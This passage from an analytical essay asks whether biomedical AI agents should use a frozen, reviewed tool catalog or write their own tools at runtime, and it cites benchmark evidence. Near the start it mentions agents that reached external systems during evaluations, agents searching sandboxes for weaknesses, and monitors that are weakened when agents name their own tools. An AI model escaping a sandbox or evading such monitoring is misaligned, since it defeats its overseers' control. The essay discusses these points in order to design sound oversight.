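Sandboxes can also fail, as they did in 2026 when AI companies' agents reached external computer systems during laboratory evaluations. A fixed tool list is therefore useful even inside a sandbox, because an agent that can only fill in a drug name has very little with which to attack the sandbox. Letting the agent write tools removes that limit and makes the design rely more on the sandbox, which an agent able to run any program can search for weaknesses.

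No sandbox limits what an agent can get done through people. Biomni designs laboratory protocols for scientists to carry out, and a technician who follows one does bench work that the agent could not do itself. The limit on that work depends on the technician's judgement.

The limit by subject was never very firm, and once the agent can write tools, it depends almost entirely on how the orchestrator behaves. Python is a general-purpose language, so a program counts as biomedical because of its purpose, which the orchestrator decides. Designers cannot simply forbid code from outside the field, because biomedical work uses so much of it. Biomni, for example, had to read hundreds of inconsistent Excel files before it could analyze body temperature.

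Drexler expects a system to reliably lack abilities far from its task, such as theorem-proving in a vision system or driving in a translation system. This is reasonable for a network trained for one job, but not for a biomedical agent whose orchestrator is a general language model trained on text about almost everything.

His other suggestion is to watch which services a system uses. A system that organises food production would normally call services for preparing and delivering food, so a call to a service for synthesising neurotoxins should trigger a warning. A frozen catalog suits this monitoring because reviewers know what each name in it means. An agent that writes its own functions also writes their names and descriptions, so the monitor has to work out each function's purpose from its code.

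Even a perfect limit by subject would not prevent an agent from writing harmful tools within that subject. For example, a model that predicts whether a molecule is toxic clearly belongs in drug research. A short program can use it to rank a million molecules with the safest first, or with the most toxic first. The two programs may differ by a single word, and both fall within drug research.

The limit by process can survive when the agent writes tools, but it is only as good as the reviewer. An early example is EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s. It stored its problem-solving rules as code so that it could write, change and test them. Ren and colleagues note that its practical success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. They think modern agents also need a reliable way to evaluate changes.

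The reviewer should also be independent of the writer. Drexler recommends comparing rival designs, sending them to outside reviewers and having teams attack them, and notes that all three methods require independent participants. By this standard, the checks in TTE are weak, because the same language model writes a function and its test. STELLA's checks are somewhat stronger because its critic runs on a different company's model, although the critic mainly judges the results of an analysis. The agent in *CAR* adds each tool as soon as it has written the code, so no process limits which tools it adds.

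If the tool list is frozen, a hospital can know in January which tools the agent will be able to call in December, whereas a review process guarantees only that somebody will have approved them. Review still limits the agent if the reviewer can refuse a tool and the agent has to wait for the decision. Review after a tool's first use may catch a mistake before the second, but it does not limit what the agent can do.

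### Did the reviewed tools limit much to begin with?

Defenders of tool writing can reply that all of this overstates how much the tools matter. The orchestrator was general before anyone let it write a tool. It could already reason about any subject, combine harmless facts in a harmful way, and give the user a program to run. Drexler himself says that developing a capability means implementing a system that provides it. In a sense, then, a model that can write code already has every ability its code could supply.

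On this view, a new tool is mostly a convenience. An agent without a half-life function can still work out a half-life in plain text, though more slowly and with more mistakes. Saving the function makes the next calculation easier but doesn't add a new kind of ability. People worried about what the agent might do should therefore study the orchestrator, which makes the plans. A list of approved functions may give them false confidence.

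The case against tool writing also starts from the fact that the orchestrator is general and nobody can fully inspect it. The system's limits, and what people knew about them, therefore came from the tools alone. In TxAgent, every request to an outside database goes through a specification that a person has reviewed. If the orchestrator also writes the tools, the least understood part of the system decides what to do and creates the tools it uses to do it.

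Drexler gives this case some support. He proposed giving opaque networks separate, identifiable resources for particular abilities, so that people could test those resources thoroughly and see when the system uses them. A function the orchestrator has just written is identifiable in that it appears in a log, but nobody has tested it in the way he had in mind.

Each side is right about some agents, and the tests of Biomni help show which. Huang and colleagues found that, on eight research tasks, Biomni scored an average of 402.3% higher, in relative terms, than its language model alone, but only 43.0% higher than a simpler agent that could call functions and run code. On 52 biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions, the language model alone got 6.0% right, a coding agent got 12.8% and Biomni got 17.3%.

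With so few exam questions, the gap between the coding agent and Biomni is only two or three answers, which makes the exact figures unreliable. The overall pattern still suggests that a general model gains a great deal once it can run code and call functions, and usually less from the specialised tools and planning that Biomni adds. Those additions did matter a good deal on questions that required searching biological databases, where Biomni scored 74.4% and the coding agent 40.8%.

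Tool writing therefore seems to add little for an agent that already has an interpreter. If Biomni saved one of its programs as a permanent tool, it could do the same job faster and more consistently, but it could already write and run that program without saving it.

The design would not stay bounded for an agent like TxAgent, because permission to write and run its own tools would give it code execution for the first time. It could then loop over thousands of records, or do things that no tool on its list does, without a person deciding whether to run the code. At present, TxAgent can at most put a program in its final answer, and the user can decide not to run it.

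### Services that develop other services

Drexler anticipated something very like runtime tool creation, even though it may look like a departure from his picture of narrow services. He describes all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of this space, and a task that falls in a gap between regions is one for which nobody has built a service. A system could match tasks to services by cosine similarity, as TTE does when it searches its library.

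If no existing service can handle a task, a service that develops other services can build one on demand. This takes longer than using an existing service and costs more the first time. For tasks that the developing service cannot handle, he imagines a further layer of AI research systems, which cover broader areas at still greater cost. TTE, which writes a function when its search finds no match, is close to a small working version of this scheme.

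Unlike a self-modifying agent, a system in this scheme develops a new ability by building another system to provide it, and does not need to change itself. Drexler summarizes this as "stable systems build stable systems". He concedes that people may naturally call it self-modification when new code automatically replaces old code. But he thinks it usually works better to collect data from many copies of a system, improve it centrally, and test the new version before releasing it.

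The agents in this field differ a good deal in how far they keep the writing of a tool apart from its use:

| System | Who writes the tool, and when | Check before the first real use |
|---|---|---|
| TxAgent's catalog | Separate agents, before release | Automatic test cases, then human experts |
| ToolMaker | A separate system, before any agent uses the tool | A language model judges the output on example inputs |
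| STELLA | A separate agent, during the task | The agent that wrote the tool tests it |
| TTE | The system that answers the question, during the task | Automatic checks, with a test from the same model |
| Biomni | The orchestrator, during the task | None for disposable code |

STELLA seems to follow Drexler's scheme in having one agent make tools and others use them, but that separation is not enough to provide the benefit he wanted, because a tool can't be tested extensively while another agent is waiting for it. By this standard, only TxAgent's catalog and ToolMaker properly separate development from use.

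Drexler also thinks that basic research into better algorithms and training methods could run quickly with little human guidance, because its results need not affect the world directly. But he thinks applications need strong human guidance, which he regards as part of making something useful. A function that calculates when a patient should take the next dose is an application as soon as somebody relies on it, so his reasoning counts against letting an agent write and use such a function without human oversight.

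Even if an agent met all of these conditions, the limits would apply to each service separately, and the collection would stay open-ended. Drexler accepts this. He says that an integrated and extensible set of services is itself general AI, and differs from the familiar picture of it mainly in terminology, in concreteness, and in not assuming a single agent. He also warns that linked services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and calls for more study of how to avoid it.

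An open-ended collection suits his purpose, which was to make self-modifying agents unnecessary, but someone who wants a biomedical agent to stay narrow has a different aim. A hospital that installs STELLA gets the Tool Creation Agent along with the existing tools, so it needs to know the limits of everything that agent might add, which it cannot learn by testing the existing tools.

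## Does fitting a model loosen the limit more than writing code?

When an agent writes a new function, a reviewer can read it and work out what it does. Reading the code is much less useful when the agent fits a model, because the parameters that determine the model's predictions are learned from data and do not appear in the code.

*Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019) attributes a model's predictive power to its training data, which a developer can use with a few function calls. It concludes that source code review and exhaustive coverage testing do not apply to trained models. Coverage testing means running every part of a program at least once. In a simple neural network, every input goes through the same multiplications and additions, so a single test runs nearly all the code but shows almost nothing about how the network treats other inputs.

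The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) lists three places where a fault may lie: the data, the program that fits the model, and the underlying software framework. A reviewer who reads only the fitting program has not checked the data, and the model's behaviour may change whenever somebody updates the data.

### Frozen models and frozen trainers

A frozen model has fixed parameters, so it always gives the same prediction for the same patient data. A frozen trainer has fixed fitting code but produces new parameters each time it runs. Either can be an entry in a frozen catalog, with a name, a description and a version number. But a reviewer who approves a frozen model has approved the function the agent will use, whereas a frozen trainer will produce functions that did not exist during the review.

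ToolMaker's biomarker tool trains a classifier on whatever tissue slides the user supplies. It becomes a frozen trainer once someone has reviewed it and locked its code. STELLA built its perturbation screen during a task, so nobody had reviewed even the code.

Epidemiologists already use a catalog that contains frozen trainers. *DataSHIELD* (Avraam, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for analysing health records without moving them from the institution that holds them. The system is built on R, a statistical programming language, but analysts can only call permitted functions, and a filter on the server rejects everything else. Some of these functions fit regression models and return the fitted weights, but withhold predictions for individual people, which might reveal private information. The operator knows exactly which code will run, but an analyst who picks a different outcome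 to predict will get a different model from the same code.

A frozen trainer is equivalent to a frozen model only if everything else it depends on is also fixed, including the data, the outcome, the settings, and the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. In that case, reviewers might as well run the trainer once and approve the model it produces.

### One trainer, two opposite models

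The following example uses invented figures. Suppose a cancer hospital's catalog has a tool that fits a logistic regression, a simple model that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It uses two blood measurements, *x*₁ and *x*₂. A fitted model has two weights and a third number called the intercept, and it makes a prediction in two steps:

- It calculates a score, *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*.
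- It converts the score to a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Reviewers have read every line of the trainer and found no mistakes.

An agent calls the trainer with past patients' records. The model learns to predict the label column, which is 1 if the patient's cancer returned within a year and 0 if it did not. The trainer returns weights of 0.8 and −0.5 and an intercept of −0.2. For a new patient with measurements (2, 1), the score is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.9, which gives a probability of about 0.71 of recurrence within a year.

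The agent then calls the trainer again with the same patients but a different label, which is 1 if the patient was still cancer-free after a year. This time the weights are −0.8 and 0.5 and the intercept is 0.2. The same new patient now has a score of −0.9 and a probability of about 0.29.

The code has not changed, and both answers are correct, since a 71% chance that the cancer returns is a 29% chance that it does not. But if a later step in the agent's program takes the second model's output as the risk of relapse and books extra scans for anyone above 50%, this patient would miss the scans, as would most others who need them.

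The two models are exact opposites because the trainer picks the weights that minimise −Σ[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)], where *y* is each past patient's label. Swapping the 0s and 1s in the labels exchanges the two terms in the brackets, and reversing the sign of every weight and the intercept turns *p* into 1 − *p*, which exchanges them back. The trainer can therefore produce the exact opposite of any model it can produce, and a reviewer cannot tell from the code which one an agent will get.

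Most changes of label have subtler effects. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its label was a patient's future care costs. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. At the score threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

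Obermeyer and colleagues then used the same method to train three predictors, each on a different label. Of the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk, 14.1% were Black when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. They concluded that the solution was to change the labels, not the fitting procedure. When they worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined health and cost, their measure of bias fell by 84%.

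### Restricting the family, the data and the target

Designers who want a model-training tool in the catalog can restrict the family of models it fits, the data it may use, or the target it may predict.

The model family is the set of functions the trainer can produce. In the cancer example, three numbers define each function. Raising the first measurement by one unit multiplies the odds of the outcome by a fixed factor, which is e^0.8, or about 2.2, in the relapse model. The family therefore excludes any model in which very low and very high values are both dangerous, as they are for many blood measurements. A reviewer who approves the family knows the shape of every possible model but not whether a high value will raise or lower the predicted odds.

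Allowing only one model family can also make predictions worse, because it will sometimes exclude the most accurate model. *TabBioMed* (2026) compared 23 models from four broad families on 94 biomedical datasets and found that no family was always best.

DataSHIELD also limits the size of a regression. By default, it refuses to fit a model with more than 0.33 parameters per person in the data. The cancer model has three parameters, so ten patients would satisfy this rule. That is too few for a reliable model, but the rule is meant to protect privacy, not ensure accuracy. A list of permitted functions can still allow a large family of models. *Deep generative models in DataSHIELD* extends the same approach to neural networks that learn to generate artificial data, a far larger family than regression.

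Restricting the data limits which patterns a model can learn and whose records it might reveal. DataSHIELD's operators decide which datasets each analyst may use, and Avraam and colleagues say these should be snapshots that do not change during analysis. But restricting the data does not control how anyone uses the model afterwards. If the hospital allows only adult records, the model learns nothing about children but will still return a probability if somebody enters a child's measurements.

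Restricting the target fixes what the prediction should mean. A rule that 1 must always stand for a relapse within a year would have prevented the mix-up in the cancer example. Restricting the target is less effective at preventing forbidden predictions, because a permitted target may be closely related to a forbidden one. In the experiment on health costs, the 3% of patients ranked highest by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of all costs. The model trained on costs did somewhat better, at 16.5%. A hospital that banned cost prediction but allowed health prediction would still have a fairly good cost predictor.

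### From a small regression to a large biological model

A person can check a small regression after the agent fits it. In the cancer example, a doctor who knows that a high first measurement is a bad sign would immediately notice that its weight was negative in a model meant to predict relapse. This check takes less time than reading most programs, so an agent could reasonably stop and wait for it.

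Nobody can check a large neural network this way. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the few coefficients of a linear regression, which come from summary statistics of the training data, with the billions of weights in a large model, which can retain details of individual records. Staff at secure environments for health research check results before researchers may take them out. They can check a table or a graph by hand, but *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) reports that the vast majority of trained models are too complex for manual checking, and that these environments had no mature process to replace it.

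An agent rarely trains a large biological model from scratch. It is more likely to fine-tune one, which means training somebody else's model further on new data. Fine-tuning weakens all three restrictions. A limit on the model family restricts little if the family is a network with billions of adjustable weights. A limit on the new data does not cover the original developer's training data, which the hospital may never have seen. A limit on the new target does not cover what the model could already predict, and some of that ability may survive the fine-tuning.

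Fine-tuning can also undo restrictions that the original developer chose. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that leaving data out of a protein model's training lowers its performance in the area that data covers, but that this restriction does not last once users can fine-tune the model.

A limit built into a model's training data therefore holds only while the parameters stay fixed. An agent that can only send inputs to a frozen model and read its predictions stays within the limit. If the catalog also has a fine-tuning tool, or if the agent has a code interpreter and a copy of the weights, reviewers can no longer rely on the limit. As Brännvall and colleagues point out, nobody can withdraw weights after sharing them, whereas the provider of a query service can restrict it or shut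 it down.

### The case for fitted models

A fitted model is in one respect much safer than a program. Whatever its weights, a logistic regression only takes in numbers and returns a probability, whereas an arbitrary program might delete a file, contact a server or call another tool. Giving TxAgent a reviewed regression trainer would therefore loosen its limits far less than giving it a Python interpreter, which would let it do much more than fit regressions. Designers still have to store models carefully, since some file formats can carry code that runs when someone opens the file. The argument is weaker for a large model that generates text or molecules, because its output is much less narrow than a probability.

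A fitted model can also be easier to test. The usual method is to hold out some patients at random, fit the model to the rest, and compare its predictions with the held-out patients' known outcomes. TTE has no known answers to compare with when it writes a function, so the half-life function with the wrong units could pass its checks. Measurements from 200 held-out patients would easily reveal an error that large in a fitted model's half-lives.

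Whether fitting a model loosens the limit more than writing code depends on the kind of limit. A frozen trainer for a small family of models adds very little to what an agent can reach, but it leaves the reviewer knowing less about what the resulting tool will compute. Held-out testing partly makes up for this. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes such testing as providing a guarantee about average performance on future data from the same source as the training data.

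### What a held-out test leaves unknown

A guarantee of average performance does not establish that the right label was chosen. In the cancer example, the held-out patients have the same reversed label as the rest, so the two opposite models get the same score. The three predictors of health needs also performed reasonably well on held-out patients, even though they would have selected quite different people for the extra care.

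The guarantee also does not extend to patients outside the population that supplied the training data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from their genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any one of a group and do about as well. The models differed only in which variant they used from each group. They performed about equally well on held-out data from the mostly British training population, but their performance varied far more on people outside it. A model's rank in the first test was only weakly correlated with its rank in the second (0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

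D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that many different models fit the data equally well and the test cannot separate them. It can happen even when the formula is known to be correct. For example, early in an epidemic, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the number of people each case infects per day and *D* is the number of days a case stays infectious. The early data determine only this difference. In an invented example, β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.4 with *D* = 5 both give a growth rate of 0.2, so they fit the first weeks equally well, including any days held out for testing. But in the standard epidemic model that D'Amour and colleagues use, about 30% of the population would be infected at the peak with *D* = 10, and about 15% with *D* = 5.

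A model can also predict well on held-out patients and still reveal who was in its training data. Researchers test for this separately, by trying to tell from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on a given record. Brännvall and colleagues warn that a failed attempt may only mean that the test was too weak. In their example, a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand. It would flag about one of 1,000 training records by chance, so a few more flags from real leakage would not stand out.

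Agents can fit many models and report only the best, which can make a worthless model look mildly useful. Suppose an agent makes 100 models that guess at random whether each of 100 held-out patients will relapse, and half of the patients do. The best model will probably get more than 60 right. *AutoScientists* (2026) tests agents, including Biomni, on 24 biomedical tasks in which they train their own predictors. The agents get feedback on validation data during development, but for the final test they receive the inputs without the answers. A hospital could similarly keep its final test answers outside the agent's sandbox and score only one model against them.

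## How much performance does a frozen catalog cost?

Freezing a catalog lowers an agent's performance on tasks that no reviewed tool covers, because the agent cannot write the missing tool. It can improve performance on tasks the catalog does cover, since an agent allowed to write tools will sometimes use a poor one of its own instead of a good reviewed one. The net effect depends on how often each of these happens and how much it matters.

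Let *c* be the share of tasks that reviewed tools cover. Let *g* be the average gain in accuracy on uncovered tasks when the agent may write its own tools, and let *ℓ* be the average loss from the same permission on covered tasks. Then:

cost of freezing = (1 − *c*)*g* − *cℓ*

Suppose a frozen catalog covers a share *c* of an agent's tasks. The agent gets a share *a* of the covered tasks right and a share *b* of the uncovered ones right, by reasoning or from memory, so its accuracy is *ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*. If permission to write tools lowered its accuracy on covered tasks by *ℓ* and raised it on uncovered tasks by *g*, its accuracy would be *c*(*a* − *ℓ*) + (1 − *c*)(*b* + *g*). The accuracy lost by freezing the catalog is the difference, (1 − *c*)*g* − *cℓ*, which doesn't depend on *a* or *b*.

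The following figures are invented. Suppose the catalog covers 80% of tasks, self-written tools add 15 points of accuracy on the rest, and *ℓ*, the accuracy lost on covered tasks when the agent can write tools, is 2 points. The agent could lose those 2 points by ignoring the reviewed tool on one covered task in ten and scoring 20 points lower on those tasks. Freezing the catalog then lowers overall accuracy by 0.2 × 0.15 − 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.014, or 1.4 points. Over 1,000 tasks, the agent that writes tools gets 30 more of the uncovered tasks right and 16 fewer of the covered ones.

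The frozen catalog is the more accurate design once *c* exceeds *g*/(*g* + *ℓ*), which is 88% with these figures. If the agent's own tools make it worse even on uncovered tasks, *g* is negative and freezing improves accuracy at any level of coverage. The evidence conflicts on whether *g* is positive or negative.

The formula measures only accuracy. It gives a wrong dose and a misspelled gene name the same weight, and it leaves out security flaws in tools the agent writes itself.

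### What a growing library adds

Lu and colleagues came closest to directly measuring how much a fixed catalog lowers performance. Their method, TTE, writes a missing function in the middle of a problem. They used a library of materials science tools on chemistry and physics questions, either keeping the library fixed or letting TTE add to it. In chemistry, the score was 56.1% with the fixed library and 59.5% with the growing one. In physics, the scores were 58.5% and 61.8%.

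Freezing the catalog therefore lowered performance by a little over 3 points in each subject, which seems small given how poorly the library suited the questions. Only 26% of the materials tools were used at all in chemistry, and 38% in physics. A hospital would choose tools for its own work, so its coverage should be higher and, other things being equal, its performance loss smaller.

Most of the new tools were also rarely reused. In chemistry, 24% of the tools that TTE added counted as reused at least once, and 2% as reused five times. Much of the gain therefore probably came from solving the problem at hand, which a disposable tool could have done equally well.

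It is hard to know how far these results apply to a biomedical agent. The main experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and a current model would write better code. That could raise *g*, although a current model might also need fewer tools. None of the subjects was biology. Lu and colleagues also kept only questions that require a calculation, whereas TxAgent mostly looks up facts.

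This comparison uses questions from SciEvo, a benchmark that Lu and colleagues built with TTE itself. Starting from an empty library, TTE scored 62%, against 56% for CheMatAgent, which has a fixed set of chemistry and materials tools that experts selected. TTE also led on two older collections of science questions, SciBench (45% against 34%) and SciEval (30% against 23%), so its advantage is not limited to its own benchmark. However, the two agents differ in many ways besides whether the library can grow.

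The measurements also seem unreliable. Without tools, GPT-3.5-turbo scores 33% on SciEvo in one table and between 50% and 55% on each of its four subjects in another. A 3-point gap means little when the baseline varies by about 20 points. GPT-4o, a newer and generally stronger model, scores lower than GPT-3.5-turbo in all four subjects. The stated marking rule allows a numerical error of one part in 100,000, yet the silver-plating answer that Lu and colleagues count as correct differs from their reference answer by about 7%.

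STELLA provides the main biomedical evidence. Jin and colleagues tested it on 50 biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Averaged over three runs, its accuracy rose from 14% (roughly 7 correct answers) to 26% (roughly 13) as the number of trials rose from one to nine. They present the rise as direct evidence that STELLA improves with experience.

More trials also give STELLA more attempts, more criticism from its Critic Agent and more stored plans. Jin and colleagues did not test a version with tool creation switched off or explain how nine trials produce one answer. Accuracy also rose from 52% to 63% on LitQA, a set of questions about the research literature, where it is less obvious why new software would help. At least part of the improvement probably comes from the extra attempts. With only 50 questions, a score of 26% also has a standard error of about 6 points.

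The 26% score was the highest in a comparison with models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Opus and OpenAI's o3. Companies have since released several newer generations, so that score is a poor guide to how an agent would score on the exam now. A stronger orchestrator might answer more of the questions without any new tool, which would shrink STELLA's gain.

### Human-written skills and self-written ones

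More recent experiments have mostly studied skills. A skill is a stored package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a class of tasks. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, each with fixed data and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail. It tested 18 configurations, each pairing a language model with a harness, the software that runs the agent's loop and connects the model to its tools. Every configuration attempted every task three times with human-written skills and three times without.

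The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 configurations improved. The gain was largest in natural science, where the pass rate on 14 tasks rose from 42.0% to 70.8%.

In one flood-risk task, agents could already do the required calculation but did not know which one to do until a skill told them. They had to use streamflow records to identify which river stations were at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised a threshold or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and they passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the US Geological Survey's standard distribution and gave the function calls for it, they passed 68.5% of the time.

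Li and colleagues also had three configurations write their own skills. One session studied the task and wrote the skills, and a fresh session then tried to solve the task using them. All three configurations scored lower than they did with no skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These results give rough values for both terms in the formula. Removing the human-written skills leaves every task uncovered, so *g* is about −8 to −12 points. The self-written skills scored 26 to 36 points below the human-written ones, which is what *ℓ* would be if an agent always preferred its own skills. On these figures, freezing the catalog would improve accuracy whatever its coverage.

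That conclusion would be too strong, because the agents often didn't use the skills they had written. Li and colleagues inspected 12 runs from the GPT-5.5 and Gemini configurations, and in 10 of them the agent never opened the skills. An agent that ignores its skills should score about the same as one without any, so it is unclear why these configurations scored 11 points lower. Missing runs explain little of the gap. Gemini had 8 missing out of 261, and even if they counted as failures, they would account for only about 1 point at its usual pass rate.

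In the Claude configuration, writing the skills sometimes kept the agent from completing the task. In one run, the agent produced a correct file during the writing session but saved it in a temporary folder because it was instructed not to solve the task. The run ended before the solving session delivered anything.

The most striking example of a harmful skill is also doubtful. For a task about a 3D scan, the self-written skill treated the coordinates as millimetres and applied a conversion factor of 1,000. Both solving runs used it and submitted a mass that was wrong by three orders of magnitude, but ten days later someone changed the marking program to accept the millimetre reading as well. A better example is a task on measuring vital signs by radar, where the self-written script left out a cross-check found in the human-written skill and set limits on plausible values that were too loose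 to catch its own implausible output.

The 16.6-point gain also overstates what typical human-written skills add, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter by quality. On their 12-point quality scale, the skills in the benchmark average 10.1, compared with 6.2 for those in general circulation. Even so, human-written skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, in some cases because they led the agent to use a more elaborate method than the task needed. So 16.6 points is a reasonable estimate of what a good, well-matched catalog can add.

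Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) found a similar pattern in financial agents. In *Knowledge or Calculator?*, they tested agents on 12 kinds of investment task, such as building a portfolio or estimating losses in a market crash. Across eight models, human-written skills raised the average score by 0.162, from 0.366 to 0.528. Skills the agent wrote for itself during the task added 0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero, and roughly doubled the amount of text the models processed.

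The agents had only 12 turns to write the skills, reload them and solve the task. In a smaller follow-up with four models, where the system no longer cut long documents short, self-written skills added 0.039, but human-written ones still did better by 0.066. Bek and colleagues also found faults in three of their scoring rules. Correcting them reduced the gain from human-written skills from 0.218 to 0.192 in the six models that ran without severe failures. The advantage of human-written skills remains after these changes, but "no benefit" is probably too harsh a description of self-written ones.

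### How far skills stand in for tools

Skills are a looser category than narrow tools, and many are only text. Li and colleagues collected 767,430 skills and found that about 60% consisted of a single file of instructions. A text skill can specify which statistical test to use, but the agent needs another way to run it.

Bek and colleagues separated the two kinds of help. They gave some agents only the human-written documents and others only the executable tools:

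| Task | Neither | Documents only | Tools only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.366 | 0.422 | 0.561 | 0.528 |
| Estimating losses under stress | 0.017 | 0.086 | 0.469 | 0.281 |
| Identifying the main risks | 0.023 | 0.382 | 0.029 | 0.332 |

Tools mattered most for calculation, and documents mattered most for knowing which categories to use. The risk-identification result is partly an artefact, because the document listed the four labels that the marking program accepted. Agents with both did worse than agents with tools alone, apparently because reading the documents used up turns. They also had to call the tools through a different interface, which may have contributed.

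In this study, the self-written skills were documents, and the agents that wrote them could not run scripts. The fair comparison is therefore with the human-written documents, which scored 0.422 against 0.371 for the self-written ones. This shows that an agent's notes are worse than an expert's, but not that its programs are, which is what matters for deciding whether to allow runtime tool creation.

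SkillsBench has nearly the opposite limitation, because its agents work in a computer terminal and can write and run code in every condition, including the one without skills. That baseline resembles Biomni much more than TxAgent. The 16.6-point gain measures how much reviewed material adds to an agent that can already write disposable tools, but not how much an agent would lose if its designers removed the interpreter, as a strictly frozen catalog would require.

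The evidence from skills is therefore good support for having a reviewed catalog, and weaker support for forbidding everything outside it.

### Skills that improve against a test

People who favour self-written tools can reply that these experiments gave the agent only one attempt, whereas programmers rarely get a program right first time and improve it by testing. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent do the same. The agent attempts a practice version of a task four times, each time with a different strategy, and writes a skill based on how the attempts that passed differed from those that failed. A separate session checks the skill for problems such as answers copied from the practice task, and fresh agents try using it before the next revision.

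Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, go a step further. The instructions for improving skills are themselves a skill, which the agent first improves by the same procedure. It then uses the improved instructions to produce a skill for each task. Both papers use 83 of the SkillsBench tasks. The table sets their results beside the earlier ones, with all scores out of 100:

| Study and model | No skills | Self-written, one attempt | Improved on practice tasks | Human-written |
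|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | – | 61.2 |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | – | 66.5 |
| Li and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | – | 60.8 |
| Bek and colleagues, eight models | 36.6 | 37.1 | – | 52.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.9 | – | 56.8 | 43.6 |
| Tao and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna | 45.5 | 42.9 | 60.7 | 56.4 |

With practice, an agent can write skills that beat the human-written ones on average, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. SkillEvolver beat the human-written skills by 13 points in its own paper, but scored 54.5%, slightly below them, when Tao and colleagues ran it with a different model and harness. They also confirmed the earlier result for a single attempt, since GPT-6 Luna did a little worse with its own untested skills than with none.

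The practice tasks help the agent a great deal. Zhang and colleagues made them by changing the data and filenames in each SkillsBench task while keeping the same form of test. Tao and colleagues' starting instructions give the agent the complete practice tasks, including the reference solutions and marking code, and tell it to read that code to find out what earns a reward. The final test tasks stay hidden, so this is not cheating, and Zhang and colleagues fairly compare it to reading the labels in ordinary supervised learning. But each skill still comes from practice on a task very similar to its test task, with the solutions available.

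In one case, an agent had to export the parts of a 3D scene as separate files. Its first attempt produced a merged part that was far from the correct shape. The agent then looked at the program that had generated the correct answers and copied its rule for grouping parts into the skill, along with a script. The new skill passed all five tests.

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method applies only where a program can reliably score the result. A laboratory may have such a program for routine work, such as converting file formats or recalculating doses from past cases with known answers, but it has none for a new research question.

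Human-written skills also kept their lead in natural science, the field closest to biomedicine, scoring 67.1% against 57.1% for the improved skills. Tao and colleagues repeated the comparison with another model and with another harness, and human-written skills led by 2.8 and 1.5 points. Natural science had only 14 tasks, so these results are suggestive at best.

Their breakdown by task type comes closest to measuring the two terms of the formula. On 19 tasks, the agent never succeeded either alone or with the human-written skills, so in effect the catalog did not cover them. With the improved skills, it passed these tasks 30.5% of the time. On another group, the agent failed without skills and passed at least 40% of the time with human-written ones, but only 29.2% of the time with the improved ones. Both *g* and *ℓ* therefore look large, but both are probably exaggerated because Tao and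 colleagues sorted the tasks using the same scores. A task that the agent failed only by chance with the human-written skill would fall into the uncovered group and make the improved skill look better.

All the practice takes place before the final test, and the skill does not change during the test. Someone could therefore review the finished skill and freeze it, and Tao and colleagues recommend reviewing skills before deployment. TxAgent's designers similarly had language models draft the catalog and experts check it. The result is therefore good evidence for letting machines write catalog entries, but little evidence about letting an agent write them in the middle of a task. It may even reduce the performance lost by freezing. If an agent can draft good entries using about 9 million input tokens each, as in this study, reviewers can cover more tasks before release, which raises *c*.

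### Choosing from a large library

Adding tools raises coverage but makes it harder for the agent to find the right one. Lu and colleagues tested TTE with libraries of 100, 250 and 500 tools, using three language models, four subjects and two search methods. Accuracy was lower with 500 tools than with 100 in 18 of the 24 combinations. The worst case was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on materials science questions. It scored 35.8% with 100 tools but only 24.0% with 500, which was below the 30.1% it scored without tools.

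They attribute this to tools with similar descriptions. TTE retrieves the three closest matches for each step. If a library has one function for estimating how fast the kidneys clear a drug, a search for it will probably succeed. If the library later gains four versions, one each for adults, children and dialysis patients and one that uses an older formula, the right one may not be among the three results. Even if it is, the model has to tell it apart from two others that look almost the same.

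Splitting a problem into steps and searching for each one gave better results than searching with the whole question, but the larger library still did worse in 9 of the 12 comparisons that used this method. Lu and colleagues suggest searching in stages, first for the right field and then for the tool.

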